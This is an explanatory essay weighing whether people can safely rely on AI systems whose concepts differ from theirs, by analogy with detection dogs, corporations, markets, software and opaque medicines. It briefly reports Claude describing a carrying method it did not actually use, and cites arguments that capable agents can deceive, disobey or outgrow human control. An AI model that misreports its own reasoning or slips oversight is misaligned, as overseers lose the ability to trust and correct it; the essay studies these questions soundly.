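# Relying on animals, institutions, software and AI without sharing their concepts

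## What it means to rely on an agent whose concepts differ from ours

People depend every day on agents that do not represent the world as people do. In the broad sense common in biology and engineering, an agent is anything that has goals and takes actions, such as a rat in a maze or a self-driving car. Four kinds come up repeatedly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Working animals, such as guide dogs and police dogs, act on smells and sounds that their handlers often cannot perceive. Corporations act on accounts, contracts and internal rules that no single employee knows in full. Markets turn millions of separate decisions to buy and sell into prices that nobody chose. A market fits the definition only loosely, since it has no goal of its own, but people plan around prices much as they plan around a dog's behavior. Complex software, such as the programs that run a bank's payments,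 consists of code that almost none of its users have read.

Some writers infer from these cases that an AI system can be safe without thinking in human concepts. Whether they are right depends on what made the familiar cases safe, when they were safe. Several of the words in the inference can also be misleading.

### A dog's categories and a legislator's

Legislators define illegal drugs by listing substances, with thresholds and exceptions, but a police dog checking luggage at an airport sorts by smell. Many narcotics have no odour of their own, as Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulation and Delivery Systems of Cocaine and Methamphetamine Scent Mimics*, so the dog detects by-products of manufacture and decay, which for cocaine include methyl benzoate and benzoic acid. A trainer can therefore use cotton treated with benzoic acid in place of cocaine. Samples of one drug also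 vary, and no trainer can present every variant, so the dog must respond to new samples that smell enough like the old ones. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* describes this as stimulus generalization, the grouping of things that seem alike and so probably lead to the same result.

A narcotics dog usually alerts to suitcases that contain illegal drugs, but it can also alert to a legal substance or miss an illegal one. Indiana legalised hemp in 2019, defining it as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC, the main psychoactive compound, but hemp smells just like marijuana. "Bath salts" (synthetic cathinones) are illegal, but trainers had not taught dogs to detect their smell. In *The Ability of Narcotic Detection Canines to Detect Illegal Synthetic Cathinones*, certified narcotics dogs detected none of the samples in 26 of 29 runs. Twelve dogs then learned the new smell within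 a month.

In this comparison, a concept is a way of sorting things that an agent uses when it perceives, infers or acts. Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main answers: mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects such as the meanings of words. The working definition is closest to the abilities view, on which having the concept of a cat might amount to telling cats from other things and drawing some inferences about them. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the word more strictly, for elements of deliberate conscious thought that a thinker can recombine. By that standard, a detection dog may have no concept of cocaine. But the same entry notes that researchers who study animals often ask a more modest question, whether an animal's behaviour generalizes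 across a whole category. That question is more useful to a customs officer, who needs to know what the dog will respond to and can leave open whether it deliberates.

The agent's sorting depends on an internal representation, a state inside the agent that carries its information about the world. This could be a pattern of activity in a dog's brain, a set of entries in a company's books, or the numbers passing through an AI model. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates four questions about such a state: whether it carries information, whether that information is useful for the agent's goals, whether it is in a format the rest of the agent can use, and whether the agent does use it. A rat looking for food in a maze may register the texture of the walls in detail without this affecting where it turns. If the rat starts looking for a place to climb out, the same information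 becomes useful. For anyone relying on an agent, the last question matters most. It is also the hardest to settle from outside, because a state can hold relevant information in a convenient form and still have no effect on what the agent does.

### How an AI model comes to have representations

Developers choose a modern AI model's data, network design and rewards, but they do not write its concepts, which form during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the process. A model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and each connection between units has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, the model works through an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Over billions or trillions of examples, these adjustments lead the layers to pick out features that improve the model's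 performance. In an image model, the early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. Developers then train the model further, for instance by rewarding outputs they like and penalising those they do not.

Li and colleagues trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in Othello. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the model developed an internal representation of the state of the board, and that its behaviour changed when the researchers altered that representation. The alteration matters because merely finding the board's state recorded inside the network would not have shown whether the model used it, which is the gap that Baker and colleagues warn about.

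Because the features form in training, developers have to discover them afterwards. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies its Claude models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Anthropic's researchers could still identify some of them. When Claude added 36 and 59, they found two computations running in parallel, one estimating the answer and the other working out its last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had given the same answer a person would, but not by the method it described. Tracing even a prompt of a few dozen words took the researchers several hours and captured only a fraction of the computation.

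Developers turn such models into AI agents by adding software that lets them plan, use tools and act over many steps. As of December 2026, these agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. A person who delegates a day's work to an agent also leaves it to make many small decisions.

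### Not sharing and not inspecting

People often conflate two worries about AI, that its concepts differ from ours and that nobody inspects them. We share many concepts with a colleague without inspecting hers. She means roughly what everyone else in the office means by "invoice", "urgent" and "Tuesday", though nobody has ever examined her brain to check. Anyone can read a published program's source code, though few do, and the code may divide up the world in ways that match none of the user's concepts. For example, a calendar program may store every appointment as a number of seconds from a fixed date, and its users get to their meetings without ever thinking in those terms.

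An agent is opaque when the people relying on it cannot or do not read its internal workings. The colleague and the program are both opaque in this sense, but whether people can read those workings matters when something goes wrong. A programmer can open the code and look for the fault, while a handler cannot do the same with a dog. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary of *Adkins, Jr. v. State* (2026), the state's Court of Appeals observed that a police officer who smells marijuana can describe what happened, whereas "a dog cannot explain its response", so judges assessing the evidence look to the dog's training, certification and performance in the field.

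Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares users of opaque AI systems to dog handlers. Wood also points out that people trust one another despite being opaque to one another, so trust has arguably never required transparency. That seems right about opacity, but it helps less with unfamiliar concepts. Colleagues can do without inspection partly because they share so many concepts that each can guess what the other would count as an emergency or a finished job. Unfamiliar concepts in a program are tolerable partly because somebody could read the code if it mattered. Neither case shows that people can do without shared concepts and inspection at once. The dog is a better precedent because handlers do manage without either, and an AI model with unfamiliar concepts that nobody has traced would be in the dog's position.

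### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way. This does not require confidence, since a climber with only one old rope may rely on it while doubting that it will hold. Trust is reliance with something added, and philosophers have argued for forty years about what that is.

The discussion mostly starts from *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which the philosopher Annette Baier held that to trust people is to rely on their good will. Mere reliance can rest on anything dependable about them, including fear and greed. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier wrote. If someone has poisoned food on the shelves of the local shop, customers may have to go on buying there, counting on new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit. Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits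 were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier's phrase, "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed", is more careful than the claim later writers often drew from it, that every breach of trust is a betrayal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects objections to the appeal to good will. People seem to trust strangers without assuming that the strangers wish them well, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good will without trusting the victim. Katherine Hawley proposed instead that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it. The comparison with AI doesn't require choosing between these accounts.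 Here, trusting an agent means relying on it and also expecting good will or commitment from it, so that a failure counts as a betrayal or a letdown as well as a breakdown.

It remains open whether anyone can trust an AI system in that sense. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, argue that trusting something is a way of treating it as a person, whereas we merely rely on an alarm clock or a climbing rope. They compare two AI projects. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude discusses the model much as if it were a person, which at least makes trust a coherent attitude. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to have no agency, and they argue that talk of honesty is out of place for such a system and that its designers should aim for the reliability of a good calculator.

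People mostly need to be able to rely on an agent with unfamiliar concepts, and a handler can rely on a dog without settling whether it bears anyone good will. One of Baier's examples suggests that people sometimes also need the agent to share their understanding of what its job includes. A babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple, and paints it. His good will may be beyond question, but he has misjudged the extent of his job, which Baier says normal people can pick up from cues. An agent that organises its own day's work has far more room for this mistake than one that does only what its trainers drilled into it, and a shared understanding of the job can help prevent the mistake where good will cannot.

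### Warranted and safe reliance

Reliance is warranted when there are good grounds for it, but people often rely on things for other reasons. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) contrasts warranted reliance with reliance merely induced by a system's fluent prose, framing or interface. Habit can also induce reliance, because each satisfactory use makes a person more willing to rely on a system, whether or not it has become more dependable. Severe failures may be too rare to correct this. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the growing gap between reliance and dependability "calibration debt". The problem applies to banks and dogs as much as to chatbots. Long, comfortable reliance is some evidence that an arrangement works, but it is weak evidence about failures that happen once in a generation.

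Reliance can be warranted even when failure is possible. It is safe, in the sense used here, when the risk is acceptable given the benefit, and reasonable people can disagree about where that line falls. American judges have recently disagreed about it in cases involving drug dogs. In *Stephon Ford v. State of Florida* (2025), Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal considered a dog named Polo, who gave the same alert for marijuana, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine, and whose handler could not tell an alert to illegal marijuana from one to hemp or medical marijuana. The court held that such an alert could no longer justify searching a car by itself, but it upheld Ford's conviction because the police had followed the law at the time. In December 2025 a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled the other way. According to the State Bar of Michigan's summary of *United States v. Saine*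 (2026), the judges reasoned that probable cause, the legal standard for such a search, concerns "probabilities, not certainties", and that a possible innocent explanation does not necessarily defeat it.

The dogs' noses were as accurate as before, but legislators had changed what counted as illegal, so sorting by smell matched the law less well. Judge Pratt, who agreed with the Florida ruling, suggested two remedies, neither of which would require a dog to know anything about the law. Police could train dogs to ignore cannabis or to signal it differently, or officers could ask questions to rule out lawful cannabis before searching.

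## The argument that we already trust such agents

Some writers argue from precedent that people can rely safely on AI whose concepts differ from theirs, because they already do so with dogs, corporations, markets and software. These writers usually give the argument in a sentence or two, with an example, but the full version has four premises.

1. People rely on animals, corporations, markets and software whose concepts they neither share nor inspect.
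2. That reliance is mostly safe.
3. What makes it safe lies outside the agents' internal representations, for instance in testing, in limits on the agents' power or in the threat of a lawsuit.
4. The same conditions hold for advanced AI, or people can make them hold.

The argument's conclusion is that AI does not need to share human concepts to be safe. Advanced AI here means systems that do a wide range of tasks with little supervision, at least as well as skilled people.

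The argument matters for how developers spend their effort. Some researchers hold that an AI must share people's concepts before it can share their values. On that view, developers have to identify a model's concepts, and perhaps change them, before they can make it safe. If the argument from precedent works, they could leave the concepts alone and concentrate on tests, limits and liability.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

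"AI need not share human concepts to be safe" can be read as saying only that sharing concepts is not always necessary. One agent that is safe without sharing them is enough to show this. A narcotics dog that sorts by smell is an example, provided its handler can safely rely on it for that job. An AI system that does one narrow job under similar conditions could be another. This weak conclusion doesn't need premise 4, and it leaves open what people should do about advanced AI.

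The strong conclusion is that people can rely on advanced AI in the way they rely on dogs and banks. This conclusion does need premise 4, because whatever made the dog safe may be missing from the AI. Someone can therefore accept every example of a dependable dog and still reject the strong conclusion.

Something can also be useful without being necessary, so a few safe agents with strange concepts would not show that shared concepts add nothing to safety. Most drivers who don't wear seat belts arrive unharmed, but seat belts still make driving safer.

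### How philosophers test an analogy

An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they also had living creatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) recounts Reid's argument and explains John Maynard Keynes's terms for the parts of an analogy. The known similarities are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar case that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the new one. Reid could list several similarities, but there were a great many other features of the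 Earth that he could neither confirm nor rule out on the other planets.

Counting the similarities between two cases does little to show that what is true of one is true of the other. Among swans, "has the same colour as" has the same logical structure as "is the same length as" among lines. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to think that lines of equal length do. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required that the two cases share observable properties, that the similarities be causally related to the feature in question, and that no essential part of the familiar case be known to be missing from the new one. For example, physicists had modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, and then discovered that heat is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so the analogy no longer met Hesse's standard.

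Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, considers Hesse's requirements too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but his argument was still a good one. Bartha keeps two conditions. In the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the similarities and the feature that the argument extends to the new case. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, which rules out any critical disanalogy, a difference that breaks the connection.

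English judges have applied something like this test. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable when a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer made a customer ill, partly because the customer had no chance to examine the contents first. A court later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repairs caused a lift to collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and knew about its defects. The outcomes depended on whether the victim could have found the fault, not on how similar the objects looked.

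Dogs and AI models are both opaque, both sort the world in unfamiliar ways and both learn from training. People who compare AI to animals tend to begin with these obvious likenesses, but they fail Bartha's first condition, since opacity and unfamiliar concepts, which wolves share, don't make a dog safe. A dog's safety has more to do with its trainer's tests, the leash, the limited damage one dog can do, its owner's accountability and generations of breeding. The argument from precedent has to show that advanced AI has counterparts to enough of these.

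The philosopher John Norton goes further and holds that a good analogy rests on some fact that covers both cases. Galileo could infer mountains on the moon from points of light beyond the edge of the sunlit part, because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. For dogs and AI, such a fact might be that any agent is safe, whatever its concepts, if it can do little harm before somebody stops it. If that is true, it supports reliance on AI directly, and the dog is only an illustration. Supporters of the argument would still have to show that somebody could stop the AI in time.

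The argument from precedent draws on at least four analogies, but they may not strengthen each other in the way textbooks say that several analogies with the same conclusion do. A police dog is safe largely because it is weak. Corporations, which Katja Grace has used as an example in debates about AI risk, are far from weak. If they are safe to deal with, it is mostly because courts can fine them and customers can leave. Robin Hanson has argued that law matters more than shared values in the case of robots too. An AI system that is stronger than a dog and harder to punish than a corporation would resemble both but lack what makes each of them safe.

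The encyclopedia entry also distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion more probable from those that show only that it deserves investigation. Franklin claimed the second for his analogy when he wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The argument from precedent supports the strong conclusion at least in this second way. It gives people a reason to investigate whether outside controls could be enough for AI, but this is much weaker than a reason to put an AI system in control.

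### Oxen, pigeons and handlers

The best-known comparison between robots and animals is Kate Darling's book *The New Breed* (2021). Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, thinks comparing robots to humans is a mistake that leads to stories about robot uprisings and robots taking everyone's job. In the Science Friday interview *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots* (2021), she proposed looking instead at the long history of work with animals, which have a "very different type of intelligence". Oxen pulled ploughs, horses let people travel further, and pigeons carried the mail. The psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to use pigeons to guide missiles. Darling would like robots to supplement human skills as animals have, by giving people abilities they lack.

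Darling also argues that the manufacturer or trainer of a robot should be held responsible for the harm it causes. Some of the earliest known laws hold a person responsible when an ox wanders into the street and gores somebody. For a large part of the Middle Ages, however, courts put animals themselves on trial, with defence attorneys. Darling sees the same mistake in proposals to hold robots accountable.

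Darling's history supports premise 1 better than premise 2. Lawmakers wrote rules about goring oxen because oxen gored people. The history does show that people found ways to live with animals that sometimes did serious harm, and that they didn't need to understand the animals to do so. Darling also assumed that robots would stay specialised. In 2021 she could say that they "can't completely take over anyone's job", and she cited Elon Musk's failed attempt to automate a Tesla factory fully. AI agents that finish a day's skilled programming on their own fit that description much less well, and less specialised agents could do more kinds of harm than an ox can.

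A post on Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) gives the comparison with animals its most appealing form, the sheepdog that is both a family pet and a farmyard helper. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, argue that such analogies are misleading about the moral status of humanoid robots, about legal liability, and about how the treatment of robots affects the way people treat one another. They accept that animals and robots can both be trained and can both help and harm people, but animals, unlike robots, suffer, according to the University of Bergen's summary of their paper. In *The New Breed: How to Re-Imagine Living with Robots*, reviewers of Darling's book ask whether people's ethically inconsistent relationship with animals is a desirable model at all.

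These objections mostly concern what people owe to robots. By Bartha's test, suffering is a critical disanalogy for that question, but not necessarily for the question of whether people can rely on robots. It would be one there too if the capacity to suffer helps keep animals safe, and it may well help a little. For example, a dog that has burned its nose keeps away from the stove without further training.

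Wood applies the earlier comparison of AI users with dog handlers to reliance, mainly in war. A combat dog is trained and usually reliable, but it can still disobey. Wood also considers two other comparisons from the military literature. Some writers liken autonomous weapons to child soldiers, which Wood thinks suggests too much unpredictability and brings in too many other moral problems. Others speak of centaurs, a fusion of human and machine, which obscures that the machine may act when no human is directing it.

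Wood mainly argues that trust comes from familiarity more than from transparency. A pet's owner often trusts it more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Pilots and tank commanders learn to sense when something is wrong with their machines. Wood therefore wants handlers to be present throughout an AI system's training, to see its mistakes and to try to trick or break it. Someone who simply buys a trained dog cannot expect it to obey, and Wood thinks the same is true of someone who buys a trained AI.

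The example of the pet owner both supports and weakens the argument, because Wood adds in a footnote that owners are not always so good at predicting their animals' behaviour. In those cases, familiarity has increased trust without improving accuracy, and people should worry about that kind of reliance. Trying to break the system provides better evidence than affection or habit, and it is the part of the proposal that would improve safety most. However, few users of a commercial AI model can take part in its training, and AI companies replace their models much faster than a handler replaces a dog, which may work with the same person for years.

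Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Fear or frenzy can make a dog err, whereas an AI system may fail because of a programming error, poisoned training data or enemy electronic interference, so its handler has to watch for different signs. An AI's mistake may also reveal a fault in the whole system, while a dog's is usually limited to one moment and place. It is also unclear how an AI could be sincere, as a dog can. Soldiers' attachment to machines is a further danger, since militaries want the machines to be expendable. Wood cites reports of one soldier who brought a bomb-disposal robot in for repair with tears in his eyes, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one.

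Networking is the most damaging difference that Wood concedes. One AI system may run many weapons at once, so a single error can spread across all of them. A dog is safe partly because a bad one endangers only the people near it, and a networked system lacks that limit. Wood proposes tying such systems to their handlers much more closely than anyone ties a dog. That may be right, but it makes premise 4 a plan for new controls that somebody still has to build and test. Wood also assumes from the start that any system in use meets the laws of war, and so is already predictable enough for soldiers to control its effects. The handler model is advice on working with systems that meet that standard, and it can't show that a given system meets it.

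### Judging by results

A more general defence of premise 3 does not rely on animals. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that being able to see inside it is neither. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually come to trust the device.

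Shen makes the idea precise with a "trust contract", which specifies the inputs a model will receive, the tasks it must do and what counts as success. The model's trustworthiness is P(S = 1 | B), the probability that it succeeds on the contract (S = 1) given the evidence B about its behaviour. If testers have plenty of examples from the conditions of actual use, they can estimate this probability directly. If they don't, they have to infer it from tests under other conditions, and the estimate is less certain. Evidence from inside the model can contribute to B, but Shen argues that testers can do without it.

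This works well for a program that reads heart scans. Shen treats AI as a tool that gives the same output every time for the same input, and so sets aside any question of its good will or integrity. He grants that a model becomes less predictable in practice when its users don't control its inputs. An AI agent of 2026 is in that position much of the time, because its next input depends on its own earlier steps and on websites and people that no tester controls. Shen also grants that looking inside the model helps when nobody has fully specified the contract. An agent given a day's work and a short set of instructions is usually in that situation.

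The most familiar examples of reliance without understanding come from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London emphasised them in 2019, and *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) collects his cases and those of similar writers. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. The cardiologist Eric Topol adds electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression. London concludes that patients should care more about whether something works than about whether their doctor can explain why. Less accurate diagnoses lead to deaths, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless those models bring some benefit that makes up for their errors. He would still limit opaque systems to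 the specific tasks they have been tested on.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that these cases are strong evidence against a total ban on opaque medical AI. They deny that the cases are evidence against preferring systems that doctors can understand, since understanding can be useful without being necessary. An accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it well. In one study that they cite, some pathologists cared less about an AI's accuracy because they wanted it only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge for themselves. A doctor who distrusts or misreads a black box may get worse results with it than with a slightly less accurate program that is easier to interpret, so a prejudice in favour of the black box could kill patients.

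Other critics start from what doctors owe their patients. A patient with an upsetting diagnosis may need to hear the reasons before accepting it. Someone choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one needs to know what a recommendation assumes, and a patient with severe side effects has more reason to persevere if the doctor can explain why the treatment is worth it. These critics would mostly limit black boxes to second opinions that a doctor can confirm independently, or to cases where the patient has little to lose. Much of their concern is about respect rather than safety, since a safe recommendation can still leave the patient with no real say in it.

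The critics' point about lithium does concern safety. A doctor who prescribes it doesn't know how it works, but can look up who took part in the trials, how many of them improved and whether this patient resembles them. With an opaque program, the doctor may not know which facts about the patient affected its output. Lithium also isn't an agent. It doesn't decide how to treat the patient, so its history supports relying on things that nobody understands, but shows little about things that make plans.

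### Asking no more of AI than of people and animals

Another way to defend the argument is to lower the standard that AI has to meet. In *Bounded Alignment*, the engineer Ali Minai (2025) proposes that people should expect no more of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities like those of animals and humans, than of "well-behaved humans and trained animals". He defines bounded alignment as behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, though not necessarily the best possible. His reason is that the abilities that make an agent useful also make it dangerous. A robot that cares for the elderly has to handle surprises, set its own intermediate goals and think of things nobody told it, and an agent that can do this can also deceive and disobey.

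An agent that "almost always" acts acceptably can still fail often in total if people make many copies of it. Suppose an agent acts acceptably 99.99% of the time and makes a hundred decisions a day. One such agent would do something unacceptable about once every hundred days, a rate many people would accept in a dog. A million copies would together do so about ten thousand times a day. If the copies shared the same fault, many of those failures could happen at once.

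Minai rejects much of the reasoning behind the argument from precedent, although his own standard sounds like its conclusion. He says that people can never know what it is like to be a bat, but that they still understand a good deal about animals because animals share their biology and many of their needs. Anyone can see why a bee stings the person who swats at it. Minai expects AGI to be much harder to understand and able to copy and modify itself, and he doubts that factory tests could guarantee how an agent that keeps learning will behave. He therefore wants developers to make AI more like living things, including in how it represents the world, so that people and AI can each form a workable idea of what the other is thinking.

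If he is right, premise 3 is false even for dogs. Part of what makes a dog manageable would be inside it, in the fears and appetites it shares with its handler. This is an argument from a position paper, not an experimental result, but it fits how handlers watch for fear and excitement, which they recognise without knowing how dogs classify smells. The argument also suggests that a dog could have very different concepts from ours and still be easy to read, because its motives are familiar.

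Minai also writes that if AGI becomes much more intelligent than people, we may be no more able to constrain its attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a clearly superior rival analogy can defeat an argument from analogy. The chimpanzee comparison is not clearly superior for the AI systems of 2026, which people still train, test and switch off. As the gap in ability grows, though, it fits better and the comparison with a trained dog fits worse.

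A simpler precedent is that people disagree most of the time and society still functions. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, answers this argument after a mathematical study of how hard agreement is to reach. In the study, a person and an AI exchange messages about a task until their estimates of some quantity the person cares about differ by no more than ε, with a probability above 1 − δ. For two ideal reasoners and one task, the number of messages they need grows at most in proportion to D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of states the task could be in. D can be very large, exceeding a billion (2³⁰) for a task that depends on thirty yes-or-no facts. Nayebi also proves that no method can guarantee efficient agreement across a huge number of separate tasks, so people have to choose where close agreement matters.

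His first reply to the remark about civilisation, which follows from this, is that some tasks need far less agreement than others. He compares making a sandwich, welding parts for an aircraft and running a nuclear power plant. People can disagree about sandwiches for centuries without much harm, so the survival of civilisation shows little about agents running the power plant. This is a good reply to the strong conclusion, but it also implies that an AI could differ a good deal from its users in many everyday jobs without doing great damage, which concedes something to the argument's defenders.

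Nayebi's second reply is that people must hold AI to a higher standard than they hold one another because they are creating it on purpose. A company chooses to build and release a model, whereas nobody chose to share the world with other people. This is persuasive as a claim about responsibility. It shows that AI's makers have less excuse if AI is more dangerous than people, but not that it is more dangerous. Dog breeders are also partly responsible for what their dogs are like, yet the public tolerates some injuries from dogs that it would not tolerate from a machine, though perhaps it is too lenient about dogs.

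### The reliance that people forget

All of these precedents come from a biased sample, because people mostly remember the arrangements they still live with. Aspirin and lithium are in the pharmacy today, but roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved. Someone who judged a new compound by what pharmacies stock would expect it to work, even though the record of drug development suggests it would fail. Similarly, hardly anyone thinks of Skinner's pigeons as a case of reliance on animals, because they never guided missiles in war. This is an objection to premise 2, since "mostly safe" may be true only of the agents that people have kept.

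Defenders can reply that the sorting helps make reliance safe. Regulators and trial doctors reject failed drugs before most patients can take them, and trainers reject unsuitable dogs. The good record of those that pass is then fair evidence about the next candidate, provided it goes through the same process. But this reply depends on failures being small enough to learn from. If a drug harms forty volunteers in a trial, regulators can keep it off the market. If a failure ended civilisation, nobody would be left to record it, so the absence of such failures from history is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

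## How different the concepts really are

Few people dispute premise 1, that we rely on agents whose concepts we neither share nor inspect, but it is truer of some agents than others. The argument from precedent depends on examples in which the concepts differ, because an agent that shares most of the concepts its users care about is poor evidence about an AI system that doesn't.

### Horses and dogs

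In the early 1900s a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none, and Hans could often answer strangers when von Osten was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tried questions to which nobody present knew the answer, and Hans's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Hans also did badly when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst eventually saw that people unknowingly bent forward very slightly after asking a question, and straightened very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans began tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second.

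Hans had a concept by the working definition, because he could tell apart slight differences in human posture and act on them. The concept did not involve numbers, so someone could rely on him for arithmetic only when they could do the sum themselves. Pfungst knew nothing about the horse's brain when he discovered this, which supports the idea that outside tests can be enough. But the commission had also examined Hans from outside and had missed it.

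Later researchers took care to avoid the same mistake, partly because handlers can unknowingly cue detection dogs too. In 2011 the psychologists John Pilley and Alliston Reid reported that a border collie named Chaser had learned the names of 1,022 objects over three years. They tested her with the objects out of the tester's sight. Chaser also learned that "ball" covered many objects and "toy" covered everything she was allowed to play with, which she could not have worked out from looks alone.

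A dog can learn a name and still apply it to new objects differently from a person. When young children learn a word for an object, they usually apply it to other things of the same shape. Emile van der Zee and colleagues reported in 2012 that a border collie called Gable went by size at first and by texture once he knew the object better. Shape hardly mattered to him. In 2025, Claudia Fugazza and colleagues found that some dogs with a gift for learning words applied them to new toys according to whether they had tugged or fetched the toys. A child and a dog might therefore pick the same toy from a familiar pile every time but differ on whether its name applies to a new one.

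Dogs and people share much more in social signals than in smell. Brian Hare and colleagues showed in 2002 that dogs were better than chimpanzees and human-raised wolves at finding hidden food by following a person's pointing or gaze. A handler controls a dog largely through signals like these. A dog's categories of smell may be very strange to us, but the handler can still call it off because both of them know what the call means. Premise 1 is therefore much less true of a dog's dealings with people, though it is true of its sense of smell.

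### Companies, prices and programs

Corporations are an odd entry on a list of agents with unfamiliar concepts, since they consist of people and keep their records in ordinary language. Their conclusions can be stranger than their concepts. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed it into what they call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if the contract was valid and the defendant did what it forbade.

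| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant do what it forbade? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them, a combination that no judge believes. The court could avoid this by voting only on the premises and deducing the verdict, but it would then find the defendant liable although two of its three judges disagree. If liability required a third condition and each judge rejected a different one, every condition would still pass by two votes to one, and the court would reach a verdict that all three judges think is wrong. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. For questions linked in this way, no procedure that treats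 all members alike and all propositions alike can turn every combination of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent group view.

A company's board can hold a position that none of its members holds, and knowing the members isn't enough to predict it. But "valid" and "liable" mean the same to a court as to each of its judges. An outsider who is surprised by the verdict can trace it to the judges' votes, and a member who finds the group's conclusion monstrous can refuse to carry it out. The dilemma is good evidence that people can live with agents whose conclusions are hard to foresee, but it is hardly evidence about agents with foreign concepts.

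In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek imagined a market in which tin had become scarce, either because somebody had found a valuable new use for it or because one of the sources had failed. The price rises, and people who use tin economise without knowing which had happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, signalling the scarcity to people who have never bought tin. Hayek thought it significant that the users do not need to know the cause.

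The price of tin gives less detail about events than a person's description would, since a failed mine and an invention that uses tin both just raise the price. A manufacturer placing this month's order needs only the price. One planning a factory that will use tin for thirty years also needs to know why the price rose, because a failed mine may reopen. The manufacturer can usually find out, because buyers and sellers know their own reasons and anyone can question some of them, though nobody surveys the whole market.

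Programmers write the categories of conventional software themselves, usually to a specification, but the categories can still be wrong. In 2019 *Wired* reported that Joseph Tartaro, a security researcher, had registered the licence plate NULL, a word that many databases use for a missing entry. He then received more than $12,000 in other drivers' fines, apparently because the software matched his plate to tickets with no plate number entered. No traffic warden would confuse a plate that reads NULL with a missing plate number. Once someone had noticed the mistake, it was easy to understand because a programmer had chosen the category, and another programmer could change it.

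### Measuring a model's concepts

No programmer chooses an AI model's categories, so researchers have to find out by experiment how closely they match ours. One common method is the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The choice depends on which objects are shown together. As *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains, people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if the third object is wine. The 1,854 objects in that study make about a billion possible sets of three. The researchers collected 1.45 million choices and used them to place each object on a limited number of scales.

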